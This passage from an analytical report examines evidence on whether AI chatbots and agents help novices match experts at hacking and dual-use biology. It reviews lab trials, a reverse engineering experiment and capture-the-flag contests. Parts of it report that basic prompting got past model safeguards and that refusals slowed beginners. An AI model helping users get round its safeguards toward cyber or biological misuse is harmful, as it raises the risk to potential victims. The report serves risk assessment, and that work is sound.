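The effect of refusals on the skill gap is harder to guess. Technical participants may know how to break a problem into questions that look innocent, in which case refusals hold back novices more and the trial understates how much AI can narrow the gap. But novices may also ask vaguer questions that never trigger a refusal, and I don't have much confidence in either possibility.

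Evidence from elsewhere suggests that refusals delay people more often than they stop them. In its work for the 2023 summit, the AI Safety Institute found with the company Faculty AI that basic prompting was enough to get past models' safeguards immediately, and that more elaborate methods took a couple of hours and were within reach of people with fairly low skill. Safeguards have changed since then. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from 2026, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of having difficulty with the safeguards, although they were asking about biology that could be misused. (Giving no indication isn't quite the same as having no difficulty.)

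Removing safeguards does not guarantee uplift either. The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Novices with those models were still no more likely to complete the work than novices without them. Refusals can't have been the main obstacle there, and they may not have been in RAND's harder chains.

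### Two biology studies with opposite results

The same worry about novices exists in biology, where researchers have run trials like RAND's that compare novices using mid-2025 chatbots with novices using only the internet. Two of these trials had very different results, and the contrast helps explain why chatbots that did so well on written tests were of so little use in whole attacks.

The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without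 it.

Like RAND, the researchers saw more progress through the early and middle stages than at the end. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In growing cells, the most straightforward of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

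Far fewer people completed the laboratory trial's sequence than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent to complete it without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a separate panel of specialists and practised forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The same happened with RAND's hard chains, and people who design such studies often seem to forget how hard these tasks are for a beginner. The mistake is expensive, since the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks that researchers can shorten such trials and that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, since leading written tests of AI's knowledge of biology have cost between about $0.4 million and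 $2.9 million.

The computer-based study gave novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. That is still a large effect, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

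The study also compared novices with experts on four of the test sets, and the novices with AI scored higher on three. On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, they got 27.7 percent right and the experts 22.2. On a molecular biology test the experts stayed ahead, with 32.5 percent against 25.3. These results come closest to supporting the claim that AI lifts novices to expert level, but they should be read with some caution. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question. Their scores were low because a question counted as correct only if they picked out every true statement in a list. The novices who took the written and multiple-choice tests were ten people from non-science backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, not at random. Many answers from ten people can give a precise estimate of how those ten perform, but not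 of how novices in general do. Some of the study's participants also had experience in testing or prompting language models.

One exception in this study was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given participants the scientific paper underlying the task, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could have contributed. In hacking, a chatbot would likewise add less for a novice who has already found a good tutorial on the weakness in question than for one starting from nothing.

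### Answers and chains

The results probably differ because a chatbot can supply an answer but can't do the physical work of an experiment. In the computer-based study, novices only had to give answers, so they could succeed by passing on what the model wrote. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory study, participants also had to carry out the procedures by hand. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written protocol doesn't.

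Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that many had made mistakes before the hands-on work began. This makes the laboratory result more relevant to hacking, which is done entirely on a computer. In one task, participants had to compare DNA sequences on a computer to choose the right pieces and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent, about double what the original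 count implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, which also responded poorly to badly written prompts. The people who received wrong advice in this task were novices, who were the least able to notice it. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

A better description of the difference may be that one study set mostly single problems, while the laboratory study set a long series of steps that all had to work. RAND's attack chains resemble the laboratory study in this respect, though they require no laboratory skills. A series can hide much of the uplift from AI. Suppose a novice attempting a five-step attack alone has a 60 percent chance of success at each of the first four steps and a 5 percent chance at the last, and a chatbot raises the first four to 90 percent without helping at the last. The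 chance of completing the attack rises from 0.6 percent to 3.3 percent. Most novices with AI would reach the final step and feel that the AI had been very useful, but then fail. In a trial with 39 people per group, we would expect about one person or none to finish in either group.

Suppose a later model also raises the last step to 90 percent. Completion jumps from 3.3 to 59 percent, although the AI has improved at only one step. This would fit what happened between RAND's trial and its retest, though the retest replaced novices using chatbots with an agent working alone, which changed more than one step. RAND recommends that researchers concentrate on such bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly produce many more successful attacks. A trial that records only completed attacks gives researchers almost no warning that AI is about to overcome the last bottleneck.

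## A crossover experiment in reverse engineering

RAND's trial had no experts to compare its novices with. The most direct published comparison covers one skill, reverse engineering. Basque and colleagues presented it in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, where it won a distinguished paper award. They concluded that novices with AI worked out what a program does about as quickly as experts.

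AI might help with this work by quickly identifying what a piece of code does. In a talk about the study, Basque and colleagues showed a function that the decompiler had turned into some 20 lines of arithmetic on variables called v4, v5 and v6. An experienced analyst might recognise the pattern, but a novice might spend half an hour on it. The AI identified it in one sentence as a well-known decryption algorithm.

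### One program with AI and one without

The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two unfamiliar programs, a small network server and an encrypted file manager. The study randomised which program came first and which came with AI. Participants worked through a web browser on a remote desktop, where they could read the code in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, but could not run the programs. For the program with AI, they had a chat box and six ready-made requests, such as a summary, better names or a search for vulnerabilities. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. Most sessions lasted about an hour, and participants could take a break of any length between the two sessions.

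In a crossover experiment, everyone tries both conditions, in varying orders. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) describes two advantages: each person supplies two results instead of one, and comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise that comes from differences in ability. But the first session can affect the second. People may improve with practice or get tired, and what they learned in one condition may carry over into the other. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body between sessions, but researchers can't make an analyst unlearn something. A novice who had AI first might have learned from it what a standard encryption routine looks like and then done better without AI on the second program, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

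Basque and colleagues relied on the random order and on using very different programs. The random order is a clear improvement on the fixed order in Meta's study. But the guidelines that Frattini and colleagues endorse also call for a statistical model with separate terms for the treatment, the session, the order, any carryover and the individual. Basque and colleagues used ordinary two-sample tests, which treat the results with and without AI as if they came from different people. Such shortcomings are common. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that researchers had properly addressed only 29.5 percent of the threats to validity.

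Using an unpaired test probably matters more for the experts' result than for the novices'. If the correlation between a person's two results is 0.5, such a test overstates the standard error by about 40 percent, which makes real gains harder to detect. The novices' gain was significant anyway, but the experts' was not, and a paired test might have found a significant gain for them too.

### Marking the explanations

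The two markers independently scored each written explanation out of eight, with seven points for specific things a good answer would mention and one for a fully correct solution. They gave identical marks to 82 of the 96 explanations, differed by one point on 12 and by two points on the other 2, so the scores don't depend much on who did the marking.

The marking scheme matters more, because it rewarded naming the standard algorithms a program used, which AI was good at. This was worth three points on the server and two on the file manager. Across 13 functions that implemented known algorithms, the names AI suggested were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for names people chose themselves. On 37 other functions, AI was right 57 percent of the time and people 65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A novice could therefore earn two or three points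 largely by repeating the AI's suggestions. Recognising algorithms is part of reverse engineering, but a scheme that gave more weight to the programs' custom code might have shown a smaller benefit from AI.

Basque and colleagues' main measure of performance was points per minute, which they call the understanding rate.

### Were the programs equally hard?

The comparison is cleanest if both programs are equally difficult. Basque and colleagues designed them with 13 experienced reverse engineers and matched them on standard measures of code complexity. Each program has 26 functions. They are 427 and 461 lines long, and they score 139 and 141 on a common index of difficulty. Among people working without AI, neither scores nor rates differed significantly between the programs.

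Other evidence casts doubt on whether the programs were similarly difficult. Basque and colleagues write in the text of their paper that 43 of the 48 participants agreed they were, but their table of survey answers shows 31 agreeing and 12 disagreeing. Experts and novices both averaged over a point more on the server than on the file manager. With and without AI combined, experts averaged 5.38 on the server and 4.21 on the file manager, and novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46.

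This could have distorted the result only if the novices happened to have AI more often on one program than on the other. Suppose that 15 of the 24 novices had AI on the server and 9 on the file manager, which is quite possible with random assignment. That alone would raise the novices' average score with AI by about a third of a point, which is far too little to double their rate.

### Large gains for novices, small ones for experts

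Novices' scoring rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute with AI, an increase of about 98 percent. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a rise this large only about 3 percent of the time. The reported effect size of 0.38 appears to be Cliff's delta. If so, a randomly chosen result from a novice with AI would beat one from a novice without AI about 69 percent of the time, ignoring ties. One novice wrote, "I would not have understood the binary half as well without the LLM".

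The paper is inconsistent about the novices' starting rate. Elsewhere, to check that self-described experts really did perform better, Basque and colleagues give the rates without AI as 0.06 for novices and 0.08 for experts. If 0.06 were correct, a rise to 0.07 would be an improvement of about 17 percent, not 98 percent.

The 0.06 most likely includes work done with AI, since the average of 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055, which rounds to 0.06. Basque and colleagues also present the scores in the same passage, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, as scores without AI, but these equal the averages over all the explanations, including those written with AI. So the 98 percent figure is probably right, and the size of the original gap in scores is unknown.

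Basque and colleagues report rates with and without AI, but not the scores and times used to calculate them, so the novices may have understood more with AI or just worked faster. Deeper understanding would matter much more than speed to someone worried about new attackers, because a determined novice can usually spend another half hour.

Experts did slightly better with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made 728 requests to the tool, nearly as many as the novices' 789. At least 20 of the experts also thought AI helped them understand functions faster, since 44 of the 48 participants agreed that it did.

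The experts may have been right about individual functions. Their viewing times with and without AI differed significantly on six functions. Four of these implemented standard algorithms, and experts with AI got through them more than twice as fast. The other two were custom code, and experts with AI took more than three times as long on them. With about 50 functions to compare, chance could easily produce two or three such differences, but the split between standard and custom code makes sense. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the authors works, suggests in a plain-language summary that experts spent the time they had saved on the custom parts. The AI's descriptions of unusual code may also have been vague or wrong, and experts may have lost time checking them.

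### False leads

The clearest harm came from asking AI to find vulnerabilities. Three participants described a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, that the AI had suggested but that didn't exist in the program. They spent far longer than average on the relevant functions, and all three submitted a wrong solution early, according to the talk by Basque and colleagues.

Participants used the vulnerability search only 34 times, and it misled someone in 3 of them, or nearly one time in ten. In the talk, the researchers describe this as 3 hallucinations among 1,517 AI responses, or less than one percent, which understates the problem because most of those requests were for summaries and names. Even the higher rate leaves out any false lead that a participant followed for a while and then dropped. One expert reported that the AI had claimed to find another kind of memory error that wasn't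 there.

People who used the vulnerability search more tended to score lower, with a moderate correlation of −0.35. This doesn't show that the search lowered their scores, because people who are already struggling seem more likely to use it.

EURECOM's summary overstates the harm by describing participants as following false ideas from the AI in about 20 percent of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 explanations contained some misunderstanding, but 10 of those came from people working without AI. Overall, mistakes were as common without AI as with it, and only the three invented vulnerabilities clearly came from the AI.

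EURECOM adds that experts were among those most affected. The paper doesn't give the skill level of the three people who reported the false vulnerability, so it is hard to judge whether experts resisted bad suggestions better than novices, but the experiment gives no reason to assume they did. If false leads slowed both groups but only novices gained much from the summaries, the skill gap would narrow partly because AI was a poor tool for experts, and a better tool could widen it again.

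### Did novices match the experts?

Novices with AI did not differ significantly from experts, whether or not the experts had AI, but Basque and colleagues did not run a non-inferiority test.

The published averages are enough to calculate a rough confidence bound on the difference between novices with AI and experts. On the program with AI, the ten participants with the highest rates averaged 0.17 points per minute, the ten with the lowest averaged 0.02, and all participants averaged 0.08. Those figures imply a standard deviation of at least 0.05, which gives a comparison between 24 novices and 24 experts a standard error of at least 0.014. If novices with AI averaged 0.07 and experts 0.08, the lower confidence bound on the difference is about −0.034, so novices with AI could still have been two points per hour behind. That is only slightly smaller than the gap of 0.04 points per minute,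 from 0.04 to 0.08, that AI was supposed to have closed.

The novices also varied widely. Five of the ten fastest participants with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten slowest. If the five fast novices averaged 0.17, like the top ten as a whole, then the other 19 averaged about 0.04, the same as novices without AI, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the average without AI includes some fast novices too. The "expert level" average seems to combine a few novices who did very well with a larger number who remained slow.

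The reason for the difference is uncertain. The ten fastest participants asked the AI about half as many questions per function as the slowest, and nine of them asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. That may be a good strategy, or able people may not need to come back. Basque and colleagues also found that people who named more parts of the program themselves understood it better, but names inserted by the AI were not associated with better understanding. One expert worried that novices would get through many programs "without actually understanding what's going on".

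The wording of the claim varies. The paper's abstract describes novices as "matching" experts, EURECOM's summary describes them as "reaching" expert level, and Basque and colleagues say in the talk that novices "approached" it. "Approached" fits the data best.

The evidence that AI helped the novices is still good. The program each novice had help with was chosen at random, so differences in talent or enthusiasm can't easily explain the improvement. By the study's own measure, AI made novices with some experience substantially more productive at reading small programs, and on average brought them closer to the experts' rate. It is less certain whether they gained more than the experts did, because Basque and colleagues did not test that.

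In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain machine instructions and tested it in a smaller experiment with 43 participants. The model runs on a single powerful home computer. It significantly improved participants' understanding of individual lines of code. The share who solved the whole problem rose from 31 to 53 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. As in RAND's trial, the evidence that AI helps with parts of a task is stronger than the evidence that it helps people finish. The result does not show how near participants came to experts.

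### Small programs and old models

Basque and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They relied on participants' own descriptions of their expertise, which can be unreliable. The programs were small, and nobody had deliberately scrambled the code to make it hard to read, as malware writers often do. AI seemed less useful on longer functions, so novices might gain less from it on a large commercial program.

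The ban on running the programs could also have affected the gap. Analysts normally use a debugger to watch a program as it runs and check their guesses directly. Losing the debugger probably hurt experts more, since they know how to use one, and it left everyone with fewer ways to catch a false suggestion from the AI. The ready-made prompts may also have favoured novices, who didn't have to know what to ask. But Basque and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts may have been worse than those practitioners write themselves.

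The participants also only had to explain the weakness. They did not have to write a working attack, get it past defences or use the access it gave them. A novice who can explain a weakness as quickly as an expert may still be far behind on the rest of an attack.

The experiment's biggest limit now is probably the age of its AI models. It took place in 2024 and 2025, with models that answered questions about one function at a time. By October 2026, *Humans vs. Machines* had tested AI agents working alone on the same two programs. Zion Basque, the experiment's lead author, has also changed how he works. In *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, written for Hex-Rays, the company that makes IDA Pro, he describes a 2026 qualifying round for the DEF CON contest. Instead of opening a decompiler themselves, everyone on his team ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,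 which operated it for them. The people suggested directions, threw out attacks that didn't work and improved the agents' tools. Some of the agents got stuck on the harder challenges, and Basque writes that an expert's skill at redirecting them is hard to measure. The experiment can't show whether novices would be good at redirecting agents, because it tested how well people read code with a chatbot's help, and agents now do that reading.

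## Evidence from hacking competitions

A hacking competition can have thousands of participants, compared with 157 in RAND's trial and 48 in the reverse engineering experiment. Competitors enter to win, many of them work for days, and the platform records which flags they submit and when. Organisers usually write new challenges for each event.

Competitions don't randomly assign players to use AI, and organisers often don't know who used it. Challenges and entrants also change from year to year, so a rise in scores can have several causes. Competition data can therefore reveal large changes in what players achieve, but they are a poor way to measure how much of the change AI caused.

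### A contest where everyone had AI

Tang and colleagues removed one of these uncertainties by giving everyone in their study the same chat assistant. Of the 95 people who entered the 24-hour university contest, 41 joined the study. The assistant offered three of Anthropic's Claude models, and 38 participants exchanged 2,299 messages with it. Participants rated their knowledge of security and reported how many security challenges they had already solved with AI. Tang and colleagues used that count to measure AI expertise, classifying the 22 people who had solved five or fewer as low and the other 19 as high.

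Among people who knew little about security, those with high AI expertise did much better. Of them, 64 percent reached intermediate or high scores, and 91 percent solved more than one challenge. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85 percent solved one challenge or none.

The paper doesn't give the sizes of these groups. The percentages fit groups of 11 and 13 people, 24 in total, but the paper's table lists only 22 participants with low security expertise, so the group boundaries must have differed. If 7 of 11 people did well, the true share for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent. Even so, chance would very rarely produce a difference as large as 10 of 11 people in one group solving several challenges and only 2 of 13 in the other.

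Few participants had security expertise but little AI expertise. Tang and colleagues mention three with at least intermediate security expertise, two of whom solved one challenge or none. Three people are too few to conclude anything about experts who are bad at using AI. The highest scorers reported a lot of expertise in both security and AI.

Skill at using AI therefore looks like a separate ability that can partly stand in for security knowledge. But the measure of AI expertise counts security challenges, so anyone who rates highly on it has also practised what the contest tested. Those people may also be more motivated. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier contests, and for four of them this was the first, which counts against practice being the whole explanation.

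The study can't show whether AI narrowed the skill gap, because everyone in it worked with AI. It measured n₁ and e₁ but not n₀ or e₀, and e₁ came from only three self-described experts.

### What beginners did with the assistant

Before the contest, 80 percent of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice they mostly delegated, most often by pasting in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". Weaker teams did this more as the contest went on. Stronger teams tended to hand over whole challenges early, perhaps to collect the easy points, and then broke the harder ones into smaller tasks.

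On tasks whose outcome was clear from the chat, people with high AI expertise succeeded 62 percent of the time and people with low AI expertise 27 percent. The high-expertise group gave the model more technical detail and led it through problems step by step. The low-expertise group ran into more errors, including refusals. It made up just over half of the participants, but about nine in ten refusals occurred in its chats. One participant in this group had bluntly asked for a target's social security number. This is some evidence that refusals hold beginners back more than experienced users, a question RAND's trial left open. However, Tang and colleagues counted only 19 refusals.

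On hard challenges, beginners often got stuck. They gave the assistant too little information at the start, it proposed a wrong approach, and they followed it for a long time because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Some then repeatedly asked for the whole solution. After asking for a whole solution, the lowest-scoring teams made another request for the same challenge 23 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and write that it succeeded only 13 percent of the time. But their appendix defines the 13 percent as the share of repeated requests that failed, so it is unclear how often repeating a request worked.

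A few beginners did much better. One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to set it new tasks, and finished second among the 12 people with no expertise. This participant later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

Security knowledge helped players guide the model. A challenge author reviewed a selection of the chats and found that knowledgeable players told the model what they had noticed, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies, and which ideas seemed worth trying. On a challenge involving the software of an unfamiliar device, one such team solved the whole first part, getting further than any of the three agents whose attempts the reviewer examined. A team that added nothing of its own got no further than the agents.

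### The same models without the players

Tang and colleagues also ran four agents on the 17 challenges, testing each agent with each of the three models available to the players. The best combination solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points. That would have put it second among the human teams, of which there were 43 judging by the published solve rates. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96.

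The second-place score came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, each of which had up to three attempts at a challenge. The worst combination scored 300 points. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since the score of the best combination's agent fell to 1,100 points with the weakest model.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the players limited the results more than the models did. This is plausible, because most teams did worse with the assistant than the best agent did with the same model. But the agents could also install tools and run commands themselves, while the players had to copy commands and output back and forth by hand.

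The agent did better with human help. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed, watched its progress and offered hints, and solved two more. This raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place, though it isn't a fair contest result because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed. In one case the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the code instead. A novice watching the same agent might well have let it keep trying.

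### Hack The Box's comparison by rank

Hack The Box, whose practice platform Meta used in its 2024 study, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. NeuroGrid was a pair of contests with 36 challenges and a 72-hour limit, one for human-only teams and the other for teams with AI agents. Entrants chose which contest to enter.

Accounts of the event give different team counts. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered. The results cover only the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted a challenge. A team could be a single person, and one player who competed alone finished in the top four of the human-only event, according to the write-up *Neurogrid CTF*.

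At least one successful entrant on the AI side did very little of the work, although the briefing calls these teams "AI-augmented", which suggests people working with some help. In another account titled *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes launching agents, checking when they stopped and encouraging them to try something else. This entrant came fifth on the AI side, with 38 of 45 flags. NeuroGrid was therefore closer to a comparison of supervised agents with people than to a test of how much AI helps people.

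Hack The Box compared the two sides at several ranks:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% faster |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 40–70% faster |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% faster |

AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was smaller among stronger teams, while their advantage in speed was larger. Hack The Box said in a press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) specifies that the comparison was with similar human-only teams. Weak teams thus solved more challenges with AI but took longer, while strong teams mostly gained speed.

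The figures on speed are uncertain. The briefing reports that AI teams were 43 percent faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, an article about the same research, describes them as marginally slower on average across all teams that solved something. The briefing uses medians, and a few very slow AI teams could raise the average enough to reverse the result, but neither document explains the conflict. The slowdown among weak teams may also be partly due to AI letting them finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

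The solve rates look more like evidence of skill compression, but Hack The Box didn't measure anyone's skill beforehand. It ranked the teams on each side by their results, then called the top 5 percent "elite" and the top 25 percent "mid career". Its "early career" tier includes all the teams, even the elite ones. The elite AI tier is only six of 120 teams, and they may have had the best agents or the biggest budgets rather than the most security experience.

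The ratio would also tend to fall near the top regardless of AI's effect, because the best human-only teams leave less room for improvement. The choice of scale also affects another of the briefing's findings, that the AI advantage grew with difficulty until it peaked at 3.89 times on medium challenges. Measured in percentage points, the advantage appears to have been greatest on the easiest challenges. AI teams solved 42.6 percent of very easy challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1 percent, a lead of 23.5 points. On easy challenges the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 percent, which is a larger ratio but a lead of only 14.2 points.

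Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This is weak evidence that human teams were better overall, because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI teams. If both sides had been equally good, the best team would have come from the human-only side about 89 percent of the time. The result does show that some people could still do things the agents couldn't, since there were three challenges that no AI team solved.

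Hack The Box sells security training to companies, and the briefing advises training staff in both security and AI. It also warns that beginners with AI suffer from a "productivity illusion", producing more without learning, which suits that business. The warning may be true, but the contest didn't test whether participants learned anything. The briefing also gives ratios for each rank without the underlying rates, so readers can't recalculate the gap on another scale.

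### Six years of student competitions

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of logs from picoCTF, a student contest run by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security institute. The contest drew 14,286 participants in 2026. Scores had changed only gradually before that year. In 2025 the fiftieth team finished 1,500 points behind the first, but in 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every challenge and were ranked by speed.

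AI had done well in picoCTF before, but not as well. Anthropic reports that when it entered Claude in March 2025, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams.

Newcomers also did much better in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20 to 26 percent in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Half of American school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth the year before.

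Whether the skill gap narrowed again depends on the measure. In 2025 the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved 81 percent of the hard challenges, while the rate across the whole field was about 6 percent. In 2026 the figures were 100 percent and a little over 18 percent. The difference between the two rates grew from about 75 percentage points to nearly 82, but their ratio fell from roughly 13 to under 6. The leading teams had reached the maximum score in 2026, so harder challenges might have separated them further from the rest.

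Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, although the platform doesn't record who used it. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before. They also argue that leaked answers would have produced late bursts of correct submissions from weaker teams, whereas the speed-up began as soon as the contest opened. These arguments are reasonable, and the size and suddenness of the change support them. Some players also told CyLab they had used agents when they contested their disqualification, explaining that the agents had found fake flags online and submitted them without anyone checking.

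The logs contain one apparent sign that players were learning less, but it is too weak to show that AI harms learning. Of the players who returned for a second contest before AI tools became widespread, 84 percent improved their rank relative to the field, compared with 41 percent of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group relied on AI and didn't develop the underlying skill, but they acknowledge that a player can improve and still drop in rank if everyone else improves more. The earlier group also comes entirely from players who competed in 2021 and 2022, and the 2022 contest was unusual because it had an expanded track for beginners.

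### What faster solving says about skill

In CyLab's logs, the median time until some team first solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This is good evidence that at least one team had a very fast method. It is weak evidence about the typical player, since the first solve always comes from the fastest team, and it doesn't show whether that team understood the solution.

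The same limitation applies to *The Death of the CTF* (2026), a white paper by a security professional on 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between 2017 and 2025. The time to the first complete break-in fell by about 16 percent a year. The median time was lower for machines released after ChatGPT than for those released before it, by 47 percent for easy machines, 32 percent for medium, 27 percent for hard and 67 percent for the hardest tier, called "Insane". The paper argues that more players or better tutorials can't explain the trend, partly because the reduction grows with difficulty. Its figures don't support that pattern, since the time fell more for easy machines than for medium and hard ones, and the "Insane" figure depends on only 15 recent machines.

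Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports a similar trend among corporate teams. In the company's annual contest for businesses, the median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024 and 827 minutes after it in 2026. About four-fifths of that drop had happened by 2025, before agents became as capable as they were in the 2026 contests. The company cautions that the challenges and entrants changed, and that preparation and reusable tools probably contributed to the drop.

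If mostly strong teams are getting faster, the speed gap between weak and strong teams may be growing. To test this, a study would need to compare weak and strong teams on the same challenges and include the teams that never finished.

### Why contests and experiments disagree

In the reverse engineering experiment, AI helped novices a lot and experts only a little. The competition results are more mixed. Beginners solved more challenges in picoCTF, but many of those in Tang and colleagues' contest struggled, and at NeuroGrid the strongest teams gained most in speed. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

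How much AI narrows the gap depends on how hard the challenge is for the AI. If a model can solve a challenge alone, a beginner only has to submit the answer, and the gap on that challenge nearly disappears. If the model gets most of the way but then goes wrong, the gap can widen, because the person who can spot the mistake gains more, and that is usually the expert. If the model is no help, nobody gains. As models improve, they can solve alone more of the challenges they used to get only partly right, which would explain why newcomers did so much better at picoCTF in 2026.

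AI has made slower progress in harder contests. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported that an AI entrant came only 18th in the main division of the July final of Codegate, a leading South Korean contest. Results like this become outdated quickly, and newer models have since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range.

Contests also make AI look more capable than it is in real security work. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by a tester at the security firm Include Security, points out that contest programs are small, while professional testers must search enormous systems and decide whether an apparent weakness matters. A beginner whose agent captures flags may get much less help from it when attacking a real company.

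The type of tool matters too. Basque and colleagues' novices had ready-made requests, while Tang and colleagues' participants faced an empty chat box. At NeuroGrid, entrants had to assemble and run agents, and 0ca regretted spending too cautiously and not trying one of the best coding agents until the last day. This had become easier four months later, at the 2026 BSidesSF contest in San Francisco, where the tester from Include Security solved almost all the challenges by giving a commercial agent a one-line instruction for each. The tester still didn't reach the top ten, where teams had automated the whole process and ran many agents at once.

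Most contests rank teams, while the experiments tested individuals. A team's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. In Tang and colleagues' contest, one person earned 60 percent of a three-person team's points. A team with one expert can use AI to cover subjects none of its members know, which gives a strong team a benefit that a lone beginner can't get. This wider coverage may partly explain why the number of teams that solved every challenge in Hack The Box's contest for businesses rose from 3 in 2025 to 15 in 2026.

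Experiments give everyone the same access to AI, but in open competitions skilled people often make more use of it. In Hack The Box's 2026 business contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. These counts probably miss some agents, because the rules allowed AI as a "co-pilot" but placed autonomous solving outside the event's scope. The counts also don't show that agents caused the high ranks. But if experts adopt AI sooner and use it better, the gap could widen in practice even though equal access would narrow it.

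People can probably become skilled at using AI much faster than they can become skilled in security. Tang and colleagues classed people as having high AI expertise once they had solved six challenges with AI, which might take a few weekends, while experts in reverse engineering had spent years at it. In the easier contests, experience without AI now helps much less than it used to. The tester from Include Security, playing alone, came fifth at BSidesSF in 2025 and estimates that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

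## How the choice of participants biases the result

Contest players, like the participants in RAND's trial and the reverse engineering experiment, chose to take part. Researchers can randomly assign access to AI, but only among volunteers. Participants then choose whether to use the AI (or, in the control group, to avoid it) and whether to stay until the end. Each of these three choices is a form of self-selection that can make skill compression look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether it changes the novices' results or the experts' more.

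### Novices who are not quite beginners

People who volunteer to spend a weekend hacking are probably keener than the average person, and often more technical. About three-quarters of the 41 students Tang and colleagues recruited were majoring in computer science or cybersecurity, although over half counted as novices or as having no expertise. Biology studies have the same problem. Half of the novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* came from biological fields. The 47 novices who took the coding tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had scientific or technical backgrounds and could already program in Python.

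*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) uses "novice" even more loosely. The study follows a single novice using an AI agent, and she is one of the paper's two authors. She had never entered a hacking contest and had taken only one university course in security, but she had spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems. The paper discloses this, calling her "novice-but-skilled". Still, someone with that background can install unfamiliar software and understand error messages, which many people can't do.

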